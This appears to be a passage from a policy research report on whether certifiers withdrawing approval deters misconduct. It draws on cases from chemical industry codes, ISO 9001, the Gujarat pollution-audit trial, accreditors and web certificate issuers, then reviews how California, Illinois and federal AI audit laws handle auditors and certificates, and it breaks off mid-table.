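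Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than other chemical companies, relative to the rest of their branch. This second result is less certain because it was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That stricter test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it would have trouble detecting an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than others, which would make them look dirtier. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not make its members cut toxic emissions faster. It may still have helped in other areas, such as checks on the companies that transported and distributed members' chemicals.

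In the formula, w was zero, so the expected penalty from expulsion was also zero. The poor results match the formula's prediction, but they don't prove that expulsions would have helped. Detection was also weak, and outside audits might have improved the results even if the association had never expelled anyone.

King and Lenox contrast the scheme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plant operators police one another. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Its members therefore feared something much worse than losing their membership. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often have third parties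 check their members.

### Trade associations that did expel members

Lenox and Jennifer Nash then compared four trade association schemes, some of which had expelled members. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises the results, which cover more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. The more polluting firms tended to join at least one scheme, while the cleaner firms tended to join another. The schemes with a history of expelling members were the ones that avoided attracting polluters.

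This suggests that the threat of expulsion can work before anyone joins. A dirty company has less reason to join a scheme if it expects to be expelled, so the membership ends up cleaner even if no member changes its behaviour. Relying parties would still benefit, because they could treat membership as some evidence of a cleaner company. But the comparison covers only four schemes, which differed in many ways besides expulsion. Lenox presents the link as speculation.

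Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the chemical distributors' association suspended several members for missing a 1992 deadline to assess themselves. All of them later complied and rejoined. The association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part in its scheme, and later expelled another nine for refusing an on-site audit, which it had made compulsory in 1998.

The suspended companies' return is the most direct sign in this research that losing membership can change what a firm does. These companies completed an assessment, but nobody measured whether they handled chemicals more safely afterwards. The 12 expulsions were also for refusing checks rather than failing them. Refusal is easy to prove and hard to excuse, so an association can punish it without a long argument about how serious the violation was. A rule against refusing audits mainly raises d, because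 companies that won't allow an audit can't remain members.

The distributors also had more to lose than most members of a trade association. Their suppliers, the large chemical manufacturers, had committed under Responsible Care to check how distributors handled their products. A distributor without an accepted audit risked losing those suppliers. Nash suggests that industry codes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on the firms they trade with. But she notes that nobody had yet tested whether the distributors' stricter scheme improved their environmental record.

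### What a firm loses with its ISO 9001 certificate

Deterrence also depends on V, the client's loss. V can be the whole institution for a college that relies on federal student aid, but it may be close to nothing for a firm with an ISO 9001 certificate. *The Financial Impact of a Withdrawn ISO 9001 Certificate* (Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho, 2016) matched 143 Portuguese companies that had lost the certificate with companies of similar size and profitability that had not, and found no significant difference in return on assets, return on sales or sales growth.

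Most of the losses covered in *Why firms lose their ISO 9001 certification* (Candido, Coelho and Peixinho, 2020) were probably voluntary, since the paper describes the end of a certificate as a choice that firms make every three years. *Factors influencing firm propensity for ISO 9001 withdrawal* (Ferreira and Cândido, 2021) reports that an average of 60,000 companies a year, out of roughly a million, abandon or lose an ISO 9001 certificate, but this figure also combines voluntary exits with penalties.

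A firm is most likely to give up a certificate when it no longer needs one. If its customers have stopped asking for ISO 9001, it loses nothing by letting the certificate lapse. A firm whose main customer insists on the certificate will renew it, and so won't appear among the 143. The study therefore probably understates how much a firm would lose if its certifier withdrew a certificate it wanted to keep.

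Other studies disagree about whether losing a certificate hurts firms. *Recovering a lost ISO 9001 certification* (Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho, 2026) lists six, three of which found that firms did worse afterward. Those three may exaggerate the harm, because many firms were already in financial trouble when they dropped the certificate, and some later went bankrupt. The most informative of the six for deterrence, by Delfino and colleagues (2024), found no effect on most firms but a possible loss for those that had sought the certificate mainly for outside reasons, such as satisfying customers. This fits the formula, since V should depend on how much relying parties care about the certificate.

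The 2026 paper also looked at 101 Portuguese companies that regained their certificate after a year without it. Over the next three years, they did no better than similar companies. Only about 17% of Portuguese firms that lose the certificate ever get it back, which suggests losing it does most of them little harm.

### Random safety inspections

Inspections can change behaviour even when there is no certificate to withdraw. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it had not chosen.

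Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or put firms out of business. Employers did not choose whether to be inspected, so self-selection can't explain the result. Extra care during the visit can't explain it either, because a few careful days would barely affect a year's injuries.

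This is the strongest study here of whether inspections work, but it doesn't show why they do. Inspectors can fine an employer and order it to correct hazards, and they may also point out dangers its managers had missed. A private auditor can point out dangers just as well, but usually can't impose a fine, and the client may be able to choose a different auditor next time. The result is therefore better evidence for government inspection than for private certification. It also suggests that modest penalties can be enough if inspectors use them.

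### What would isolate the threat

Newer research still does not show whether the threat of withdrawal deters misconduct. Recent studies from other countries mostly measure what happens when a hospital gains accreditation. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, a South Korean study, found fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes afterwards. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant overall improvement and a possible rise in deaths. Neither study can isolate the effect of fearing the loss of accreditation, because newly accredited hospitals have also prepared for an inspection and gone through it.

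A clean test would change only the threat of withdrawal. For example, a certifier could tell a random half of its clients that it will withdraw the certificate of anyone who leaves a major nonconformity open for 90 days, and keep its usual discretion for the other half. Both halves would have the same auditors and the same number of visits. If the first half had fewer violations, the threat of withdrawal would be the likely reason. The certifier would need to measure violations through an independent source, such as injury records, because clients under the stricter rule would have more reason to hide problems from their auditors.

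The deadlines in the new Medicare rule on accreditors are the closest thing so far to a test of whether the threat of withdrawal deters misconduct. But they will probably affect only a few facilities a year, all of which will already have lost their Medicare payments. Losing accreditation as well would add little to their punishment, so even a careful study of the rule may find no effect.

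## What has made private certifiers stricter?

The best-tested way to make private inspectors stricter is to stop the firms they inspect from choosing and paying them, and to have someone else repeat a sample of their work. In a randomised trial in India, these changes cut false pollution reports by about 80%. Other reforms remove bad certifiers or stop clients from escaping strict ones, but the evidence for them is weaker and comes mostly from single cases.

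### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The regulator decides on penalties, which can include cutting off a plant's electricity, but there is no certificate to withdraw.

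An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors whose reports were inaccurate. These rules looked strict, but many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements, because plants paid them too little. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile mill cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300.

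The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned half of the 473 eligible plants in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid whatever price it had agreed | A central pool paid a flat fee, averaging 45,000 rupees |
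| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay depended on accuracy |

The repeat measurements, or "backchecks", typically took place ten days after the auditor's visit, at the same spot and for the same pollutants. The researchers also used them to set the bonus. For each pollutant, they divided the gap between the two readings by the standard deviation, which measures how much readings normally vary. For example, if the auditor's reading was 140 units, the backcheck reading was 240 and the standard deviation was 200, the score was −0.5. The researchers averaged each auditor's scores. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

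Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements, or backchecks, at some of the ordinary plants. For soot and dust, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the backchecks found 59% above it. Auditors seemed to favour readings just under the limit, since 73% of theirs were between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the backchecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

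The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Better auditors volunteering for the trial therefore can't explain the drop.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. This result is less certain than the one on false reports. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules.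 When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them stayed above the limit. This pattern probably arose because the regulator was much more likely to act against large violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit ten times over, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. In a scheme that tolerates known violations, as the Joint Commission did at many hospitals, more honest inspections might achieve much less.

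### Why no single change gets the credit

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show which of them worked. With only 473 plants, separate groups for each change would have been too small to give a clear answer.

The changes also depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable, and backchecks alone may not outweigh it. If auditors are assigned at random but the plant can still bargain over the fee, the fee may not cover the cost of taking samples. Without backchecks, an auditor can easily keep a higher fee without doing the extra work, or share it with the plant. In the formula for a certifier's decision (p × S > F + L + M), random assignment and central payment remove most of F and M, the income an auditor loses by being strict. Backchecks raise p, the chance of exposure.

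There are hints that the bonus and the backchecks each had a separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been drifting down, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else that changed that January could have caused the jump. At ordinary plants, auditors reported more accurately soon after a backcheck at one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again. The researchers call the evidence on backchecks tentative.

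Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including extra monitoring and pollution equipment, and that the benefits of cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. They warn that these numbers are far from definitive. The reform was also tested for only two years, and backcheckers could eventually start colluding with auditors.

Pollution suits this design unusually well, because a second team can put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading. A college's teaching or a company's safety culture is harder to measure consistently. Tests of an AI model's abilities are more like pollution readings, provided both teams get the same version of the model and the same access to it. Random assignment is a bigger problem for AI, because it needs a pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while only a handful of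 organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models. Duflo and colleagues note that assignments should probably last more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business.

### From a trial to national rules

Gujarat adopted much of the package statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, the regulator's software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the guidelines require someone to double-check auditors' work. 3ie (2019), which funded the study, reports that auditors receive a predetermined fee. These are the main parts of the tested package, but neither organization lists the bonus for accuracy among the changes. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of the statewide scheme, so we don't know whether the 80%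 reduction lasted.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) published the national Environment Audit Rules. They also require random assignment, but less clearly than the trial's design did. One rule requires a random method for assigning auditors to projects, while another lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company) among an auditor's tasks. If companies can assign auditors themselves for audits that the law requires, they can still choose a lenient one. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, so they don't settle whether the company pays the auditor directly.

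The power to remove bad auditors is also divided. A designated agency certifies and registers auditors and may suspend or cancel their status, but the rules also let the central government debar them or revoke their registration. An auditor facing removal could therefore dispute which body should have decided. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, argues that such gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

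### How often overseers remove certifiers

Most industries rely on an overseer to remove bad certifiers. Three overseers publish lists that show how often this happens.

| Overseer and period | Withdrawals listed | Voluntary | Imposed on certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKAS, January 2020 to September 2026 | 94 | Not included | 9 |
| ANAB, January 2020 to July 2026 | 78 | 72 | 6, of which 1 for a failure |
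| IOAS, February 2019 to November 2024 | 12 | 1 | 11 |

UKAS, the British overseer, counts only the sanctions it imposes. Most of its 94 withdrawals of approval were from laboratories and inspection bodies. Nine were from certification bodies, or about four every three years. It also imposed 188 suspensions, nine of them on certification bodies. UKAS gives no reasons for these sanctions, and its figures leave out cases where a certifier lost approval for only some of its work. All nine withdrawals from certification bodies came after March 2022. UKAS may have become stricter, or the pandemic may have delayed its assessments.

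The American list is longer, but 72 of ANAB's 78 entries are voluntary, including ten that followed an acquisition. Three of the other six accreditations ended because ANAB closed the programme, one because of a scheme's requirements, and one because ANAB stopped working in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The sixth was Graybie's, which ANAB withdrew in April 2023 for "Financial/Nonconforming" reasons, six months after suspending the certifier over its finances. Six of the eight suspensions on the list were also voluntary.

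A certifier that expects to lose its approval has the same reason to leave voluntarily as a college does, and three of the six voluntary suspensions ended in withdrawal. But in most entries, the certifier stopped offering one standard, such as energy management, and kept its other approvals, which is more likely to be a business decision than an attempt to avoid discipline.

IOAS, which oversees certifiers of organic food and textiles, imposes sanctions more readily. Its *Sanctions & Withdrawals* records 11 withdrawals imposed on ten certifiers in under six years. Many were partial. For example, IOAS withdrew the Italian certifier CCPB's approval for textiles in Bangladesh and India but left its other approvals in place. An overseer may be more willing to impose a partial withdrawal because it penalizes the failing part of a certifier's business without affecting every client.

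None of these lists gives the number of approved certifiers alongside the sanctions, so they can't be used to calculate reliable sanction rates. They also record only what overseers did, and nobody appears to have tested whether a certifier withdraws more certificates after its overseer has suspended a rival. An overseer also loses fees when it removes a large certifier.

Rules on appeals can weaken even an overseer that is willing to act. While a certifier appeals to IOAS against a sanction, IOAS does not enforce or publish it. On 3 March 2022, IOAS decided to withdraw the accreditation of LETIS, an Argentine certifier, for work in Turkey, but the withdrawal took effect only on 11 May, after LETIS's appeal had failed. For almost ten weeks, buyers relying on LETIS's certificates had no warning of the decision.

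The rule protects certifiers from losing clients over a mistaken decision, and some appeals succeed in any fair system. But an overseer could delay the decision's effect without keeping it secret, by leaving the accreditation in force during the appeal and publishing the decision with a note that it is not final. It could also bar the certifier from taking new clients until the appeal is decided, which would limit the harm if the appeal failed. A state that designates AI auditors, as California does under SB 813, faces the same choice.

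### The rise and removal of ACICS

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) was the largest accreditor of for-profit colleges in the US and, by Flores's count of withdrawals, a lenient one. Its clients included two large chains, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute. Fortune's *This Watchdog of For-Profit Colleges Is in Danger of Getting Shut Down* (2016) reports that federal officials began investigating both in 2013, but that ACICS found no major problems in its reviews. In 2014 ACICS put two Corinthian schools on its annual honour roll. Corinthian closed the next year amid fraud allegations.

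Critics disagreed about the cause, though their explanations could all be true. Some thought ACICS had grown too large to police its more than 900 schools, others that its low standards attracted bad colleges, and others that it was deliberately ignoring problems. Executives of for-profit colleges held many seats on its board.

By 2016, more than a dozen state attorneys general wanted the Department of Education to stop recognising ACICS. ACICS became stricter under this pressure. Its president resigned, it promised to approve no new schools until it improved its own work, and it demanded that ITT justify its accreditation. It also tried to end the accreditation of Bristol University, a Californian for-profit college with 120 students.

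The Bristol case shows how hard it can be for an accreditor to be strict, even when it wants to. *Bristol University v. Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges & Schools* (4th Cir. 2017) recounts that an ACICS team listed 40 deficiencies in June 2015. In August, 37 remained, and ACICS issued a show cause order. After a second visit, it refused in December to renew Bristol's accreditation because 24 deficiencies were still unresolved. Bristol appealed to a review board in March 2016, but it contested none of the 24 and asked only for more time.

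When the board refused, Bristol sued. A federal judge temporarily stopped ACICS from ending the accreditation, and in April 2016 extended the order until the court could decide the case. The judge objected that ACICS had skipped a required warning, set no clear deadlines for compliance and failed to explain why Bristol should not get more time.

In June 2017, the appeals court reversed the order. The rule requiring a warning came from an edition of the rulebook that took effect on 1 January 2016, after ACICS had refused to renew Bristol's accreditation. ACICS itself had given the judge the wrong edition. Its rules allowed at most two years for correcting problems, and they guaranteed Bristol no minimum period. ACICS had therefore been entitled to refuse renewal, but it took 18 months from its decision to establish this in court. By then the government had stopped recognising ACICS, so its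 accreditation no longer gave a college access to federal aid.

A college can sometimes get such an order cheaply. In March 2020, Stratford University posted a $1,500 bond for an injunction in its own case against ACICS, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *Stratford University, Inc. v. Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* (2020). The bond is meant to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong, and this one would have covered a few hours of a lawyer's time. In an older case, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California stopped the American Bar Association from withdrawing a law school's provisional accreditation until it could decide the dispute (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Application for Preliminary Injunction*).

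The government's attempt to remove ACICS took even longer. Education Secretary John King ended its recognition on 12 December 2016, and ACICS sued within days (Cooley, *ACICS Files Suit to Overturn Loss of Recognition*, 2016). On 20 December, Judge Reggie Walton refused to pause the decision (Cooley, *Judge Denies ACICS Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order*, 2016), and he refused again on 21 February 2017 (Career Education Review, *ACICS Denied Preliminary Injunction from Federal District Court*, 2017).

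Losing recognition hurt ACICS immediately. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court declines to enjoin Dept of Education termination of recognition status* (2017) reports that ACICS told the court colleges were refusing to pay their fees, asking for refunds or planning to let their membership lapse. Federal rules gave the colleges 18 months to find a new accreditor before they lost access to student aid. Without such a period, the government could hardly have acted against an accreditor of this size. One critic said in 2016 that only the fear that ACICS was "too big to fail" was saving it.

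In March 2018, Walton ruled that the department had failed to consider documents that ACICS had submitted, and sent the case back. King's successor, Betsy DeVos, restored ACICS's recognition in April. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Another Win ACICS Preserves Its Accreditation* (2018) counts this as ACICS's second victory over a federal agency. DeVos confirmed the decision that November. In 2020, USA Today reported that ACICS had accredited a college in South Dakota, Reagan National University, where reporters found no sign of students or teachers. The department ended the recognition again in June 2021, under a new administration, and rejected the final appeal in August 2022, almost six years after King's decision.

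ACICS was strictest when it was in danger of losing its recognition, which suggests that this threat can make an accreditor stricter. But this is only one accreditor, and its toughest decision was against a college with 120 students rather than a large chain. The case also gave other accreditors reason to doubt the threat, because ACICS regained its recognition for three years as a result of a procedural mistake and a change of government.

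### Browser makers and website certificates

Of the overseers, the companies that make web browsers have the quickest and most forceful sanctions. A secure website needs a certificate confirming that visitors have reached the real site. The website's owner gets it from a private issuer, often for a fee. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each keep a list of issuers that their software trusts. If a browser maker removes an issuer from its list, visitors to the issuer's client websites see a full-page warning, and most turn back.

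In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on Gmail users, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion in July but did not tell the browser makers. After an Iranian user reported a strange warning in late August, the browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt before the end of September. The quick removal caused problems because many Dutch government websites used DigiNotar's certificates. Mozilla at first made an exception for them, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the Dutch government's request.

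Symantec was far larger, and by Google's count had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in early 2015. In March 2017, Google accused it of failing to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates without proper checks. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty and that nobody had been harmed. The two sides eventually agreed on a timetable. DigiCert, a rival, took over issuing new certificates in December 2017, and Google's Chrome browser stopped trusting Symantec's oldest certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. The oldest were those issued before June 2016, when Google began requiring Symantec to enter every new certificate in public logs, where outsiders could look for mistakes.

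Google disrupted users even less when it acted against Entrust in 2024. In June, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, it announced that Chrome would reject any certificate Entrust issued after a date that autumn, eventually 11 November. Earlier certificates stayed valid until they expired, at that time no more than about 13 months after issue, so website owners could switch certifiers at their next renewal. Mozilla set a similar cut-off at the end of November.

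| Issuer | Time website owners had to switch | What became of the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Days | Bankrupt within a month |
| Symantec, 2017–2018 | Roughly 9 to 15 months from the final plan | Sold its certificate business to DigiCert |
| Entrust, 2024 | Until each certificate expired | Sold its public certificate business to Sectigo |

Browser makers have reason to be strict with issuers because they do not depend on issuers' fees and would lose users if browsing became unsafe. They can enforce a decision through a software update, without permission from a court or the issuer. Website owners can replace a certificate quickly and often for free. The phased dates also greatly weaken the argument that withdrawal would hurt innocent people, because the harm falls mainly on the issuer's future sales.

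The burden falls on website owners, who have to replace certificates they bought in good faith, and on the browser makers' staff. A few companies also hold a lot of power. Google issues certificates itself, so it can remove a competitor, although Mozilla's similar decisions make a purely commercial motive less likely. The three cases are good evidence that an overseer can remove even a very large certifier without breaking the market. It is harder to say whether the remaining issuers became more careful, because public logs and stricter technical rules arrived in the same years. Google also tolerated Entrust's failures for six years before it acted.

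### Ships that try to escape repairs

A shipowner pays a classification society, such as Lloyd's Register or DNV, to inspect the ship's hull and machinery. Without the society's certificate, known as "class", the ship can hardly get insurance or cargo. An owner whose society demands expensive steel repairs therefore has a reason to shop for a more lenient one.

The main societies belong to an international association whose members class more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage, and they have agreed on rules for ships that change society. EU law has a similar rule for the societies it recognises. The old society must hand over the ship's full history, including overdue inspections and repairs. The new one may issue certificates only after the owner has completed the overdue work as the old society specified. If a ship lost its class or changed society for safety reasons, the new society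 must also let the country where the ship is registered ask for a full inspection.

Under the rule, owners can still move for a better price or service, but they can no longer avoid paying for the repairs by moving. In the formula, the rule reduces both F and M for a strict society, because fewer clients gain by leaving. It also adds little cost, since the old society has already listed the repairs and the owner should have been paying for them anyway. The main drawback is probably delay when a ship changes hands.

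There is little evidence that the rule makes societies stricter, and the best-known case is a failure. The tanker Erika moved from the French society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA in 1998, when the association already had a transfer agreement. In December 1999 it broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. Neither society had recorded the ship's corrosion, so passing on a list of known faults could not have helped. French courts later convicted RINA over the pollution. The EU wrote its stricter transfer rule into law two years after the spill.

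Owners can also switch to a society outside the association that has made no such promise. Port inspectors in Europe make this less appealing by publishing how each society's ships perform and by counting a society's poor performance as a reason to inspect its ships more often. An owner who leaves a strict society may then face more inspections, by officials the owner cannot choose.

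## Which AI audit laws let anyone withdraw approval?

Of the laws and bills covered here, only the EU AI Act lets an outside auditor withdraw its approval of an AI system, and certificates under the Act don't cover the general-purpose models that frontier developers train. American audits end in a report, and although two California laws and two federal proposals let a government remove a bad auditor, the developer it audited could carry on as before.

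### How California's SB 813 lost its certificates

California considered letting private bodies issue and withdraw certificates for AI models, but dropped the idea. State senator Jerry McNerney's first draft of SB 813, from March 2025, would have required the state's attorney general to designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), each certifier would have set its own requirements, certified models and applications that met them, and decertified any that did not. Joining was voluntary, but the reward was large. A defendant sued over an injury or property damage could escape liability by showing that the model was certified at the time, unless the misconduct was intentional.

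A developer would have had good reason to fear losing this certificate, because it would then have faced ordinary negligence claims for every new injury. The client's loss, V in the deterrence formula, could therefore have been very large. But the protection depended on the model's status on the day of the injury, so withdrawing the certificate after an accident would have done nothing for the people already hurt. Consumer and children's groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would have kept its protection even if its certifier had already begun decertification.

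The attorney general could also revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The committee still warned of a "race to the bottom", with certifiers lowering their standards to attract clients. It also noted that the attorney general would have little information beyond the certifiers' own audits and annual reports, and that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself.

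California's SB 813 lost its protection for developers in lawsuits before it lost certification. By May 2025, a certificate created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The January 2026 draft still required certifiers, by then called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to certify and decertify models, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). That draft no longer included the presumption, as the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) confirm. The June draft dropped certification as well.

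| Version of SB 813 | Could a model lose a certificate? | Effect of approval in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Yes | A defence against all but claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Yes | A presumption of reasonable care, open to rebuttal |
| January 2026 | Yes | No special protection |
| June 2026 | No certificate to lose | No special protection |
| Act signed in September 2026 | No certificate to lose | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

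Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply for designation as IVOs and what they must show. An IVO must demonstrate expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the result.

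The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. The procedures must take six matters into account: failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity or competence, and lapses in cybersecurity. The list is sensible, but the act doesn't oblige the agency to terminate a designation on any of these grounds, however serious the case.

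A developer would lose little if its IVO lost its designation. Under the act, nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI in California. The main effect might be in court. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice and an injured user sues. The developer can present a favourable audit that followed one of the standards identified under the act, and the user can argue that the audit was narrow or out of date. If the state had since removed the auditor for misrepresenting its findings, the user's lawyers would surely mention it. But under the act, removing an auditor has no automatic effect on the reports it has already issued.

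### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed a second law, AB 1405, on the same day. Neither law requires a developer to commission an audit, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) calls them "new audit requirements". AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register with the Government Operations Agency. By that date, the agency must open the register and a website where people can report an auditor's misconduct.

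The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from taking on a client if they have a financial or other interest, beyond a reasonable audit fee, that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. They also may not audit a system they helped design or run, or assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client on the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months.

The rule on auditors leaving to work for a client is weaker. An earlier draft barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the developer the day after signing the report, and one who hopes to do so has a reason to please the developer during the audit.

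Each audit ends with a report to the client. The report must cover the results, any deficiencies, whether the client follows its own safety protocols, and anything the auditor could not examine. An auditor who was refused access to a model therefore has to say so in the report. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so people who rely on the audit may never see it.

The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the law from its register, after giving it written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the violation or contest the removal. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. Removal would be a severe penalty because it would end the auditor's business in this kind of work. If an accounting firm in good standing violates the law, the agency notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. It is unclear from the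 text whether the agency could also remove such a firm from the register, which could matter a great deal if large accounting firms come to do much of the work.

The register will probably cover few audits at first. California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits by July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, but the legislature removed that requirement. Two companion chatbot bills that would require audits were still pending when the committee wrote its analysis.

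### Illinois: a yearly report

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in early July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the earlier California and New York laws require transparency and safety reporting but not an independent audit. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations.

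The law's whistleblower protections and its duty to file disclosures with the state start on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits start a year later, as does the duty to have a safety framework, a document setting out how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls, and list the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs to certify the results, but the developer receives no certificate that the auditor could later suspend.

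A harsh report therefore has no automatic effect on the developer's models. It can still harm the developer, because the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read it and the developer must publish a high-level summary. The law also provides for fines, with a separate limit for repeated violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Gujarat trial suggests that honest reports can change behaviour when a regulator acts on them, so the law's effect will depend largely on how Illinois officials respond to the first few reports.

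OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They may have wanted oversight, but they also had little to fear from the auditor alone, since it can embarrass a developer or give the state evidence against it but cannot stop a release.

### Two federal proposals

Two related proposals in Congress would go further. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, to gather comments before formally introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

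Under the draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs. Every large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year to check its compliance and judge whether its safety measures were adequate. The center could suspend or revoke the licence of an IVO that failed to meet the act's requirements, and could refer a developer to the attorney general. According to the sponsors' summary, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, violations of the draft's transparency and reporting rules could bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

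On 23 July, the same two representatives and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill based on part of the draft. It divides developers into two groups by their finances over the previous three years.

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
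| Outside check | Yearly audit of compliance with the developer's own framework | The same audit, plus a licensed IVO's assessment at least every six months |

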